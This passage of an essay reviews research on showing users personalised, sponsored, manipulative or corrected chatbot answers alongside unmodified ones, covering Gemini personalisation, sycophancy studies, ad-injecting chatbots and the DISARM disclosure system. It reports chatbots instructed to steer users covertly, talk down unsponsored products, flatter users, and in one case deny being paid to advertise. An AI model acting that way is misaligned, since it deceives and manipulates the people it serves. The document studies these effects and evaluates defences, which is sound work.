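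Google explains that personalisation can move individual results up or down the page, or put a block of videos above the web links for someone who tends to watch videos. One click removes these effects for a single search without changing the user's settings. But Google still uses location, language, device type and recent searches when personalisation is off. Someone who has been looking at new laptops for ten minutes may get results that reflect those searches but are labelled in the footer as not personalised. The link also replaces one page with the other without marking what moved, so users have to compare the two from memory or open both.

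Google warns that the two versions may look the same, because personalisation has little or no effect on the results for some queries. If they match, the user learns that stored data made little difference this time, which is useful to anyone who suspects Google of showing them only what they want to read. But matching results, like two matching answers from one model, are hardly evidence of accuracy, and someone in another city might still see different results. Google also says that results can change within minutes as it adds new pages, and can vary with the data centre that handles the search, so a difference between the two versions isn't always due to personalisation.

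Neither Google's help pages nor the press coverage of the launch gives figures on how many people use the link or how it affects their trust. Google could presumably count the clicks, but these wouldn't show whether users judged the results more accurately afterwards.

### Chatbots that remember the user

According to Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*, the same setting now covers AI responses in search, which might use a tennis example to explain physics to someone who often searches for tennis. In January 2026, Woodward announced in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that subscribers could let Gemini, Google's chatbot, draw on their Gmail, photos, YouTube history and searches. They could also regenerate a response without personalisation by using a link labelled "Try without personalization".

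The chatbot's link is harder to interpret than the one in search, because a regenerated answer, like an unsteered one, also differs from the original by chance. Users can also switch personalisation off for a whole chat. If they do so partway through, Gemini can still use the earlier part of the chat as context, so the "unpersonalised" answers may build on personalised ones.

ChatGPT has a more detailed notice. OpenAI says a list headed "Sources" may appear below a personalised answer, showing the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to it. The list doesn't include an unmodified answer, and OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. Some entries may surprise the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that, in the accounts it analysed, ChatGPT had created 96% of the stored memories without the user asking.

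A model's answers in personal accounts can differ a great deal from its answers with no history. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 people to paste the same questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and put the questions to the same models through the API. Asked which companies to recommend, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API and 35% of the time in people's accounts. On one multiple-choice medical question, the models gave all four possible answers across the personal accounts. Personalisation probably explains only part of this, since apps and APIs differ in other ways.

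### Advice that changed decisions but not ratings

Personalisation can change what people decide without changing what they think of the AI. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with stock market experience to rank three drug companies, with the names removed, as long-term investments. Each participant then discussed the choice with an AI adviser and ranked the companies again. The researchers assigned the adviser one of the six possible rankings in rotation, and it argued for that ranking as its own judgment. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to their occupation, income, household, age and values. For a separately assigned half of all participants, it matched its writing style to their personality. The adviser used the same facts about the companies for every participant.

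Tying the arguments to people's lives raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. Rankings also moved further towards the adviser's, by an average of 1.48 points instead of 0.98, on a measure where two rankings can be at most 4 points apart. Matching the style had no reliable effect on the rankings. Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed how people rated the adviser's answers, correctness, intelligence or likeability. There was also no detectable change in their trust in its competence or morals, or in their willingness to use it again. Trust in its competence, for example, was 5.25 out of 7 without the personal arguments and 5.41 with them.

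The participants did notice the tailoring. They rated the advice as much better suited to their situation (5.57 out of 7, compared with 3.39) and said it had influenced them more (5.20, compared with 4.46).

The effect looks smaller on one of the other measures. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. Over the conversation, the difference between their ratings of the adviser's top and bottom companies moved in the top company's favour by 27.4 points without the personal arguments and 27.6 with them. The personal arguments may therefore have changed the order of companies that participants found about equally appealing more than they changed how much participants wanted to invest.

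There was no correct ranking, so the experiment can't directly show whether people relied on the adviser too much. But the adviser could connect any of the six rankings to a participant's life, and it argued for whichever one the rotation assigned. The personal details therefore gave people no information about which ranking suited them, and can hardly have justified the extra reliance.

Other experiments suggest that the effects of personalisation vary. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of 407 people, an assistant that fitted its explanations to people's backgrounds was less persuasive than a neutral one. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) found that people trusted an AI agent less when it personalised without regard to their privacy preferences.

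### Why a notice may not be enough

Rahman and colleagues argue that a generic notice of personalisation is "not specific enough". They want the interface to show which outcome the adviser is promoting, whose objective that serves, which personal attributes it used, and which claims it emphasised because of them. They reason that participants had already noticed the tailoring and were influenced by it anyway. This makes it doubtful that a notice would have helped, but no group in the experiment received one.

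A larger experiment did test notices, though for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or balance. Sycophancy tends to raise trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who chatted live with a sycophantic model trusted its competence 8% more, and its morals 9% more, than people who chatted with one that wasn't. The larger experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), had 2,610 participants and tested banners that stayed on the screen throughout the chat. The mildest said only that the user was talking to an AI, and the strongest warned of sycophancy and its effects on relationships and well-being. The more explicit labels offset the inflated trust but didn't make people less susceptible to the AI's influence.

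Rahman and colleagues also propose, but haven't tested, showing users an unpersonalised comparison alongside the personalised case, before the adviser starts to argue for anything. In their experiment, such a comparison would have recommended the same ranking from the same facts, without the references to the participant's life. A careful reader could have seen from this that the personal details added no evidence, but others might have taken the matching recommendation as confirmation, much as people in the used-car experiment followed the AI more when its two conclusions agreed.

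### Running the answer again for a different user

Besides showing the model's answer without the user's profile, an operator could show what the model would have told someone else. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, ran tests of this kind on sycophantic answers but didn't show the results to users.

One of their invented users was a 20-year-old who believed in pragmatism and found German idealism deliberately obscure. He asked a neutral question about how to evaluate Hegel's place in the history of philosophy. GPT-5.4 took his side. It wrote that it was answering from his stated preference, and that Hegel "often seems to turn insight into fog".

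To find out whether such answers depend on the particular user, Wang, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and ran each one under 20 different sets of personal data. They sorted the questions by how many of the profiles led to sycophancy:

| Share of profiles that produced a sycophantic answer | Label | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter or fewer | Profile-specific | 5.5% |
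| In between | Mixed | 36.7% |
| Three quarters or more | Generic | 57.8% |

In a separate test, reversing the user's preference from A over B to B over A switched 94.8% of the answers to the opposite side.

On most of these questions, the model takes the user's side whoever the user is, and the preference in the profile determines which side that is. The two results measure different things, so one can suggest that the user hardly matters while the other suggests that the user's preference decides almost everything.

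The young pragmatist could learn a good deal from the reversed version. If a user who loves German idealism reads that Hegel is a great philosopher, while the pragmatist reads that Hegel is muddled, the pragmatist can conclude that the verdict depends on the reader and gives him little information about Hegel. He still wouldn't know which verdict is closer to the truth, or whether a neutral answer would be right. If both versions reached the same verdict, he could at least rule out his preference as the cause.

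Seeing the answer under another person's profile would be less revealing. For the generic questions, at least 15 of the 20 profiles produced sycophancy, so a user who looked at the answer under one stranger's profile would usually see more sycophancy. This could do harm where sycophancy always takes the same form. For example, a man who has treated his sister badly might ask whether he was in the wrong and get the answer no. If the answer is also no under a stranger's profile, he may conclude that he deserves the verdict, although nearly anyone would get the same one.

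Removing the profile doesn't solve this problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues also used real accounts of conflicts from Reddit in which other readers had judged the writer to be at fault. With no profile, a Gemini 2.5 model sided with the writer in 67.5% of cases. Adding a profile made this more common, but most of the sycophancy was present without one. An unpersonalised answer can therefore look like an independent check on a flattering one while containing much of the same flattery.

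### When the personal data are relevant

A reversed answer is a warning sign only if the answer shouldn't depend on the user's preferences. If the laptop owner's profile says he hates throwing things away, the assistant may recommend a new battery, and with the opposite preference it may recommend a new laptop. Both could be good advice. But the assistant's answer about whether the battery is worn out shouldn't change with his preferences.

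Woodward says personal data helped when he needed tyres for his family's minivan. Any chatbot could have told him the size, but Gemini also suggested a set for all-weather conditions, based on the family's road trips to Oklahoma in his photos. Without personalisation, he would have lost the more useful half of the answer. But Woodward also warns of "over-personalization". Gemini might wrongly infer that a man loves golf from hundreds of photos taken on a golf course, when he is there only out of love for his son.

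If the father asks for holiday ideas, the personalised answer is full of golf, and the unpersonalised one ignores his family's ages, budget and past trips. He would be better served by an answer that leaves out only the golf. A link that removes all personal data can't give him that, though it may help him notice what went wrong. Woodward suggests telling Gemini "I don't like golf".

Wang, Wu and colleagues compared answers with and without a profile in several ways, and asked people to rate how useful the answers were from 1 to 5. These are averages over the 13 models they tested:

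| What they scored, out of 100 | Score without personal data | Score with a profile | Usefulness without | Usefulness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 99.9 | 50.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Including the options useful to this user | 81.3 | 43.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 86.9 | 30.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Two of these scores favour the unpersonalised answers partly by design. A model can't mention irrelevant details that it doesn't have, and for questions like the one about Hegel, the judging model measured sycophancy by comparing each answer with a generic one. The usefulness ratings barely match the scores. In the sycophancy test, raters found the personalised answers slightly more useful on average, even though those answers scored far worse. Users who see both versions may well choose the one that agrees with them, in which case the display would make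 their reliance worse.

The score for useful options is a better reason to show the unpersonalised answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues collected the suggestions that models gave to 50 invented people who asked for the same advice, such as how to earn extra income. A judging model marked which suggestions suited each person, and the score is the share of those that the person's own answer included. Leaving out unsuitable suggestions, such as a career in research for someone who never finished school, therefore doesn't explain the low score with a profile.

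The omissions often followed stereotypes. On the question about extra income, the models steered women towards selling crafts and were less likely to suggest consulting to people in poor physical health. Someone who reads only the personalised answer can't tell that an option is missing. A diff between the personalised and unpersonalised lists would show the missing option, whereas a notice that the answer is personalised would not.

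An operator could try to prevent these problems instead of showing them to users. Wang, Wu and colleagues told models to consider whether the personal data were necessary before answering. With both a profile and memories in use, the instruction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for leaving out irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0. It helped much less with missing options. The share of useful options that GPT-5.4-mini included in its answers rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when it had no personal data.

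## Chatbots with a hidden sponsor or agenda

A sponsor's payment gives the operator a reason to change a chatbot's answer whether or not the user benefits, whereas personal data can at least make the answer more useful. For example, the shop's assistant might recommend a new laptop because the manufacturer pays for each sale. Three research teams have built chatbots with a hidden sponsor or aim and tested ways of telling users about it, mostly notices and labels. Only one team also tried showing users how an honest assistant might have replied, and it dropped most of that idea before its main experiment.

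### A label that half the users missed

*GenAI Advertising* (2024), by Tang, Sun and colleagues, describes a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and worked advertisements into its answers. For each topic of conversation, a program picked one of ten products at random and told the model to mention it "subtly and smoothly" and in a positive light. The program also gave the model a profile of the user's age, job and personality, guessed from the chat. The study later appeared in a journal as *Ads that Talk Back* (2025).

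The 179 American participants thought they were testing the chatbot's personality. They did three set tasks, such as planning a weekend away or drafting a cover letter, then a task of their own and three minutes of free use. About a third used a chatbot without ads, a third used one with unlabeled ads, and a third used one that showed a small blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of every answer with an ad. The link opened a window with the advertised products and the user's profile. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the weaker GPT-3.5.

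Tang and colleagues report that 49.15% of participants noticed no ads even with the disclosure. Their counts suggest that this figure is instead the share who missed the link. In the groups with the label, 29 people neither noticed nor clicked the link, 27 noticed it, and three or four clicked it. If three clicked, 29 out of 59 is 49.15%. Their later slides give slightly different numbers, with 51.7% noticing the link and two people clicking it. A larger share of participants in the groups with ads, between 67% and 88%, noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Some mistook the advertisers' web links for references, and one trusted the chatbot because "it seemed to pull information from credible sources".

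This may explain why, with GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads for randomly chosen products as more credible and more helpful than the chatbot without ads. Labelling the ads lowered the ratings on every scale, but people still rated the chatbot with ads above the ad-free one on credibility and helpfulness.

Tang and colleagues also conclude that the disclosure made people trust the chatbot less. Some participants did react that way, including one who saw the label and wrote that the chatbot was "just LOOKING for ways to sell you on something". But when the researchers asked everyone directly whether they trusted the chatbot, the answers did not differ significantly between the six groups (p = 0.64), although opinions of the advertised products did. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in trust.

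It isn't obvious that trust in the whole chatbot should have fallen much. On standard tests, the instruction to advertise lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics from 70.3% to 69.4% and on general knowledge from 64.6% to 62.2%, though a judging model rated its conversational answers as worse. A user would therefore have had good reason to doubt the product recommendations but little reason to doubt the arithmetic. Asking people how much they trust the chatbot as a whole can't show whether they made that distinction.

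The ads could still spoil an answer unrelated to shopping. One participant's cover letter for a teaching job included a passage about making classroom materials on "platforms like Canva", a design website. The participant objected to it, but someone in a hurry might have sent the letter. A "Sponsored" link below the letter would apply to the whole text. A diff against a letter written without the sponsor's instruction would mark the passage about Canva, along with anything else that had changed by chance.

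Around 18 people asked the chatbot about the advertising, often to get rid of it. "Remove the portion about nike, please," one wrote. These users wanted something close to an unmodified answer, but the chatbot was still under instruction to advertise, so any new answer it gave was also produced under that instruction. GPT-4o usually complied when users became frustrated. GPT-3.5 had trouble leaving the ads out, and one person who repeatedly asked for a cover letter without links still found a website in the final version. Another user asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, and it answered no.

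### What a label on the product leaves out

A larger experiment used labels that were harder to miss. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. A program randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

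Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and showed its suggestions in a swipeable row. One version put the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade people to pick the sponsored books. A third had the same instructions, but participants were warned that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book was labeled "Sponsored". The last version had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

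Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
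| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing a search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled that share, with similar effects across all five models. The warning and labels reduced the 34.4-point increase from persuasion by only 5.7 points, a reduction that was not statistically significant. The margin of error includes anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, so differences between the two samples could have hidden or exaggerated a small effect.

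Detection scores were low mostly because many people noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of those who used the persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, but when people did report bias, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. The score is harder to interpret for the version with labels, because someone who read every label but still thought the chatbot was fair would report no bias and score zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect this happened. They think people may have noticed that a book was sponsored without connecting this to the chatbot's arguments.

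They may have missed the connection because the chatbot talked down the alternatives as well as praising the sponsored books. It wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others. It also added caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books far more often, and tended to give them flat descriptions with little reason to read them. These last two tactics predicted a participant's choice better than anything the chatbot did to promote the sponsored books. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that talking down the alternatives caused the choices.

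Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a thriller. It spends a paragraph on why a sponsored novel would suit her, then calls a rival novel solid but says some readers find it slow. The label on the sponsored novel may lead her to discount the praise, but she has no similar cue to discount the remark about the rival, which is unlabeled because nobody paid to promote it. The unmodified answer might describe the rival as fast-paced and well reviewed. She could then see how the sponsor's instruction had changed the descriptions of both books.

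This is a strong argument for showing the unmodified answer, since a label on the product doesn't cover much of what the intervention affects. Salvi and colleagues didn't test such a display, but their neutral chatbot suggests what it might show. That chatbot described sponsored and other books in almost the same way, and its users ended up with sponsored books only slightly more often than chance would predict. No participant saw the neutral and persuasive descriptions of the same books together. People who did might discount the sales talk or still prefer the longer, more personal description.

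*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid the problem. The model first writes an answer without ads, and advertisers then compete for places between its sentences. The winning ads, which the advertisers wrote in advance, appear there, clearly marked. The original sentences and their order don't change, so the user can read the unmodified answer by skipping the ads. The operator doesn't have to run the model twice, which avoids chance differences between the two answers. However, the design only suits sponsors who are content to buy space. It can't separate out the influence of a manufacturer that pays the shop to have its assistant argue for new laptops.

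Even when ads are separate from the answer, people may prefer them where the sponsor is harder to notice. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), Ai, Liu and colleagues took 258 conversations and asked people to compare versions that differed only in the ad's position. People tended to prefer positions where the ad was harder to notice. When the ad had a "Sponsored" label, their preference shifted towards the end of the answer. An operator who followed these preferences could end up with a disclosure that many users never read, like the link in the corner of Tang and colleagues' chatbot.

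### Examples of an honest reply

Smith and colleagues' system, DISARM, was designed to show users much more than a label. It marks replies in which a chatbot uses a manipulative tactic and names the hidden aim the tactic may serve. Its prototype, described earlier, also had a crowded panel that the 12 people interviewed rarely used. To see how an honest assistant might have replied, users had to find the hidden aim in the panel's list and press "Show healthy alternative".

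The interviews contain other reasons not to blame the examples. The prototype's chatbot manipulated people so openly that many recognised it without help, which made them less interested in the disclosures. Someone who can already see that a chatbot is pushing her towards a risky investment may not need an example of a chatbot that isn't. Smith and colleagues made the manipulation subtler for the main experiment, but by then they had removed the panel, so participants couldn't use the examples when they would have been most informative. The interview participants were also friends and contacts of the researchers, all had or were studying for a degree, and a moderator watched them use the system.

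The interviews offer some guidance on where to put an unmodified answer. People made most use of what appeared in the conversation itself, such as the short tags below the chatbot's replies. They wanted the manipulative words highlighted in the original message instead of having to reread the reply in a separate view. They also preferred to see a little at first and open the details when they wanted. A panel beside the chat matched none of these habits and preferences. A link under each reply that opened the unmodified answer in the same place would fit better, although the interviewees never tried one.

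The panel's examples of healthier replies also differ from unmodified answers. Each example was tied to a hidden aim and showed what another assistant might have written. Smith and colleagues controlled the chatbot's instructions, so they could have generated a real unmodified answer to every message.

The final version of DISARM reduces the examples to a short note, at the end of a summary of the conversation, describing what a healthier version of the assistant would have done. This note is quicker to read than a second answer, but it gives the user no advice. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that learning of manipulation doesn't necessarily tell people how to interpret the advice or respond to it. For example, a man who asked how to manage his savings and learns that the chatbot has been pushing him towards high-risk choices still doesn't know what to do with the money.

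Some participants in the main experiment tried to get this missing advice from the chatbot. In 5.5% of their messages, they asked for another perspective, with questions such as "what are the other ways?". Like the people who asked Tang and colleagues' chatbot to stop advertising, they were asking a system that still had its hidden instructions.

### What DISARM changed

The main experiment had 488 American participants. They first rated, from 0 to 100, how true they thought each of eight statements was and how confident they were in that rating. The statements covered topics such as overwork, paid services and whether to trust companies with personal data. Each participant then picked one of the topics on which their belief and confidence were low, and exchanged seven to ten messages about it with a chatbot. The chatbot always had instructions to push them towards a harmful aim without revealing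 it, and could use 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

Half the participants had DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and a short tutorial on the display. From then on, a tag appeared below each manipulative reply. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might work on the reader, and the hidden aim. They could also open the summary at any time. The other half talked to the same chatbot without DISARM.

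Without DISARM, people's belief in the statement shifted an average of 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot was steering them. With DISARM, it shifted 3.3 points, which is 78% less. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a margin of error of about 4. The standard deviation was above 22 points in both groups, so some people with DISARM must still have shifted a lot.

Confidence rose about as much with DISARM (10.7 points) as without it (11.2 points), so people who had the disclosures became surer of a belief that had barely changed. This may be reasonable if they had thought through the chatbot's arguments and found them weak. But a conversation with a manipulative chatbot is little reason to feel surer of anything, and discussing a topic for 15 minutes may raise confidence whatever people learn.

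DISARM also lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. On seven-point scales, the chatbot's rating for being ethical was 4.59 without DISARM and 2.81 with it, and its rating for good intentions was 5.02 without and 3.51 with. Both differences are about 0.85 of a standard deviation. DISARM had a smaller effect, 0.52 of a standard deviation, on whether people planned to act on at least some of the advice (4.24 without and 3.23 with). Smith and colleagues point out that someone may recognise manipulation and follow the advice anyway.

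The gap between attitude and intention isn't necessarily a failure. Participants were asked about acting on "at least some" of the advice, and even a manipulative chatbot may include a sensible tip about taking breaks from work. A participant could think the chatbot unethical, reject what it was pushing and keep the tip. The effect on the chatbot's perceived capability was the same size, 0.52. People may have concluded that the chatbot was competent but couldn't be trusted to act in their interest. The experiment didn't record which advice participants meant to follow or what they later did.

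Smith and colleagues found no pushback in 40.5% of the 1,927 messages sent by people with DISARM. People argued with the content of the advice in 28.4% of messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. The 40.5% figure may overstate how often people ignored the warnings, because the count seems to include whole conversations, and everyone sent three messages before the notice appeared. Those early messages would make up about 37% of the total. The no-pushback category also includes curt refusals such as "just declining". The researchers classified messages only from the group with DISARM, so the rate of pushback without it is unknown.

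Participants who pushed back less tended to move further towards the chatbot's view, but the correlation was weak (0.28). It may only mean that people who were hard to persuade also argued more.

The chatbot had instructions to back off when a participant resisted, which may have made the display look more effective than it was. If DISARM led people to resist more, the chatbot would have manipulated them less, and this would account for part of the 12-point difference. A commercial system with sales targets might keep pushing when users resist.

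The experiments differ in too many ways to show that explaining the tactics in each reply works where a "Sponsored" label fails, though it may. DISARM's participants had to read a notice that called the chatbot potentially manipulative, and the aim revealed to them was harmful. Salvi and colleagues' participants learned that someone had paid to promote a book, which might have been a good one. DISARM also gave everyone in the group the notice, tutorial, tags, explanations, summary and closing note together. The compulsory notice may account for most of the effect, and the results don't show whether the note about a healthier assistant contributed to it.

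### Learning about the influence afterwards

An operator could also reveal a hidden influence after the user has decided. Researchers did this at the end of both of the larger experiments, because they had to tell participants how they had been deceived.

Salvi and colleagues let participants keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points with the search page, which could be chance, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by about 5 points with each persuasive chatbot. It fell by 5.0 points even among people who had seen the warning and labels all along.

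Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction, since most people stood by their choice after learning how they had come to make it. But only about a third of participants had kept their book to begin with, so a fall of 5 points amounts to roughly one in seven of them. The averages also include many people who had picked an unsponsored book and had no reason to reconsider.

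Keeping the book also doesn't show that the reveal failed. The program had chosen the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average, and a reader who liked the sound of one had no strong reason to give it up for a dollar. She might have wanted to go back to a book the chatbot had talked down, but the researchers didn't offer that. The laptop owner would be in a similar position if, after he had ordered, the shop told him about the manufacturer's payment and offered a refund but no information about batteries. An unmodified answer at that point would at least remind him of the alternative.

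Smith and colleagues told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim after the conversation and asked them to rate its advice again. The table gives the average ratings from 1 to 7:

| Rating of the advice | Without DISARM, before the reveal | Without DISARM, after | With DISARM, before | With DISARM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
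| Plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

The reveal had a clear effect on people without DISARM. But even after learning the hidden aim, they rated the advice as slightly more accurate, and were more willing to act on it, than people with DISARM before the reveal. One explanation is that people who hear an argument without a warning come to accept parts of it, and learning later that the speaker had a motive doesn't undo this. Another is that people with DISARM received far more information, because they saw tags and explanations for individual replies while the others read one description at the end. The experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of detail.

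It also leaves out the most useful measurement, a rating of the original statement after the reveal, so there is no way to know whether the 15-point change in belief lasted.

### The missing honest agent

DISARM made participants more distrustful of a manipulative chatbot, which was an improvement for them. But every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the result doesn't show that their trust became better calibrated in general. Participants did best by rejecting whatever the chatbot promoted, and someone who distrusted all chatbots would have done as well as someone who studied each reply. On the two reliance measures described earlier, the experiment can show better resistance to bad advice but can't show whether people would still accept good advice.

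Some of the distrust may have spread to AI assistants in general, which participants rated before the conversation and again at the end. Their belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18 with DISARM, but only from 4.60 to 4.54 without it. On three other questions, including whether people would act on an assistant's advice without checking it, ratings fell by similar amounts in both groups. Some extra caution about other assistants may well be healthy, but it would be a drawback if it led people to reject advice from an honest one.

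To find out, the researchers would need two more groups that talked to an honest agent, one with DISARM and one without. This agent should try to persuade people of something true and useful that they had doubted, because an agent that recommended nothing would give them nothing to accept or reject. Invented figures show how different the results could be. They give the average number of points by which people move towards the agent's view:

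| Possible result | Manipulative agent without DISARM | Manipulative agent with DISARM | Honest agent without DISARM | Honest agent with DISARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People distrust every agent | 15 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| People tell the agents apart | 15 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| Some of each | 15 | 3 | 15 | 9 |

The columns for the manipulative agent are the same in each row and close to what Smith and colleagues found. Their results fit all three possibilities. The improvement in people's ability to tell the agents apart is

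$$\text{gain} = (H_{\text{with}} - M_{\text{with}}) - (H_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{without}})$$

where *H* and *M* are the average movements towards the honest and the manipulative agent. The gain is 0 in the first row, 11 in the second and 6 in the third. Only a gain above 0 would be evidence of better-placed trust.

The result would depend on what DISARM displayed beside an honest agent. Before each reply in the experiment, the chatbot wrote down which tactic and aim it would use, and DISARM took its tags from this plan. An honest agent would plan no manipulation and get no tags, and people might learn to trust untagged replies. But they would still have seen the notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and that alone might make them distrust the agent.

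Such a plan is unlikely to be available for a real chatbot. Smith and colleagues tried using a language model to detect the tactics from the text, but its labels matched those of two researchers hardly more often than chance. The two researchers agreed only moderately with each other. Such a detector might tag an honest agent's thanks for a good question as flattery. A study would therefore need to run the groups with an honest agent twice, once with correct tags and once with the mistakes a real detector makes.

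An unmodified answer has an advantage here because the operator can produce one without deciding which sentences are manipulative. The user must then judge what the differences between the two answers mean, and may be no better at this than the detector was.

Comparison with a group that discussed the same topics with an honest agent would also help to interpret the 3.3-point rise in belief that remained with DISARM. Smith and colleagues treat a smaller change in belief as better protection, but no change isn't necessarily the right result. If an honest conversation would have lowered people's belief by 5 points, those with DISARM ended up about 8 points too high. Part of the rise may not even come from the chatbot. The system offered people topics on which they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people give them again. If this accounted for 3 points in each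 group, DISARM would have prevented nearly all of the chatbot's real influence, rather than 78%.

Testing an unmodified answer in this way would also require an agent whose hidden instruction improves its advice, as the engineer's instruction about laptops without security updates does. An honest agent with no hidden instruction wouldn't be enough, because its delivered and unmodified answers would differ only by chance. DISARM's disclosures could help users choose between the two answers, because they state the aim behind a reply. For example, a customer might read that the shop earns money from each laptop, or that his old one no longer receives security updates.

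## Corrected and rewritten text shown with its original

A factual corrector is a program that looks for false statements in a model's draft and removes or rewrites them before the user sees the answer. Unlike a sponsor's instruction, it changes the answer for the user's benefit, so the unmodified answer will usually be worse. Suppose the shop's assistant writes that a new battery costs $15 and the corrector changes this to $60. A customer who also reads the draft sees the wrong price. He may trust the assistant less because it made the mistake, or more because the corrector caught it.

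### One sentence in five versions

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested whether a system should show users the doubtful parts of an answer or hide them. It used eight ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people. The biographies averaged about 154 words and 34 separate claims, 43% of which were false. Human checkers had already labelled every claim as true or false, and the study used these labels in place of an automatic corrector.

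The 148 participants all worked for the same technology company. Each saw one of five versions of the biographies and imagined being a journalist who needed the facts. After reading a biography, they judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and they could follow a link to Wikipedia to check. They did this four times, then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5. In the table, bold type stands for coloured highlighting:

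| Version | How one sentence appeared | Trust | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950 | 3.22 | 78% |
| Doubtful content highlighted | He studied architecture **before moving to Paris in 1950** | 3.23 | 66% |
| Reliable content highlighted | **He studied architecture** before moving to Paris in 1950 | 3.31 | 78% |
| Doubtful content removed | He studied architecture [..] | 3.87 | 86% |
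| Doubtful content made vague | He studied architecture before moving to another country in the 1950s | 3.87 | 90% |

Trust differed between the versions (F(4, 141) = 5.89, p < 0.01), which accounted for about 14% of its variation. The two groups that didn't see the false claims trusted the AI more than each of the other three groups did (p < 0.05), and also rated the answers as more correct. The five groups didn't differ reliably in how relevant, concise, complete or coherent they found the answers. The version with content removed scored lowest for completeness, at 3.07 compared with 3.45 for the untouched one, but with about 30 people in each group this could be chance. Hardly any participants had heard of the people in the biographies, so they couldn't tell what had been removed.

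Do and Geyer conclude that hiding false content calibrates trust better than showing it. On a five-point scale, trust rose from 3.22 for the untouched answers to 3.87 for the corrected ones. The corrected answers were more accurate, so people had good reason to trust them more. But the rise isn't evidence of better calibration, because nobody knows how reliable an AI must be to deserve a 3. Stretching the scale to run from 0% to 100% is too crude to settle the question, but it would give the opposite result. Trust would be 56% for the untouched biographies, where 57% of the claims were true, and 72% for the corrected ones, where all of them were. People's trust in the untouched answers would then be almost perfectly calibrated, and they would trust the corrected answers far too little.

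The judgments of single statements look more useful because each had a right answer. However, the two groups that didn't see the false claims did reliably better than the group with doubtful content highlighted, but not the group with the untouched answer. Hiding the false claims also made the task easier. The false statements came from the original biographies, so people with the untouched version had just read them in the AI's answer and had to doubt that answer to reject them. People with the shortened version had never read them there and could reject them without forming any view of the AI.

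The highlighting helped surprisingly little. The highlights were based on the human labels, so a participant who took orange to mean false, or blue to mean true, could have judged nearly every statement correctly. Yet the group with orange highlights on doubtful content had the lowest score. That group also followed the Wikipedia link for only 37% of the biographies, compared with 56–60% in the other groups, though this difference could be due to chance. Perhaps these participants didn't understand the highlights or didn't trust them.

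Some people may also find such a display absurd. Do and Geyer cite an earlier study in which Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted the parts of AI code suggestions that programmers would probably need to edit. Participants wondered "why the AI was highlighting its own mistakes" and thought it shouldn't show them at all. A user who opens an unmodified answer full of errors might well ask the same thing. The operator can justify showing that answer only if the corrector sometimes makes mistakes.

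### When the corrector makes mistakes

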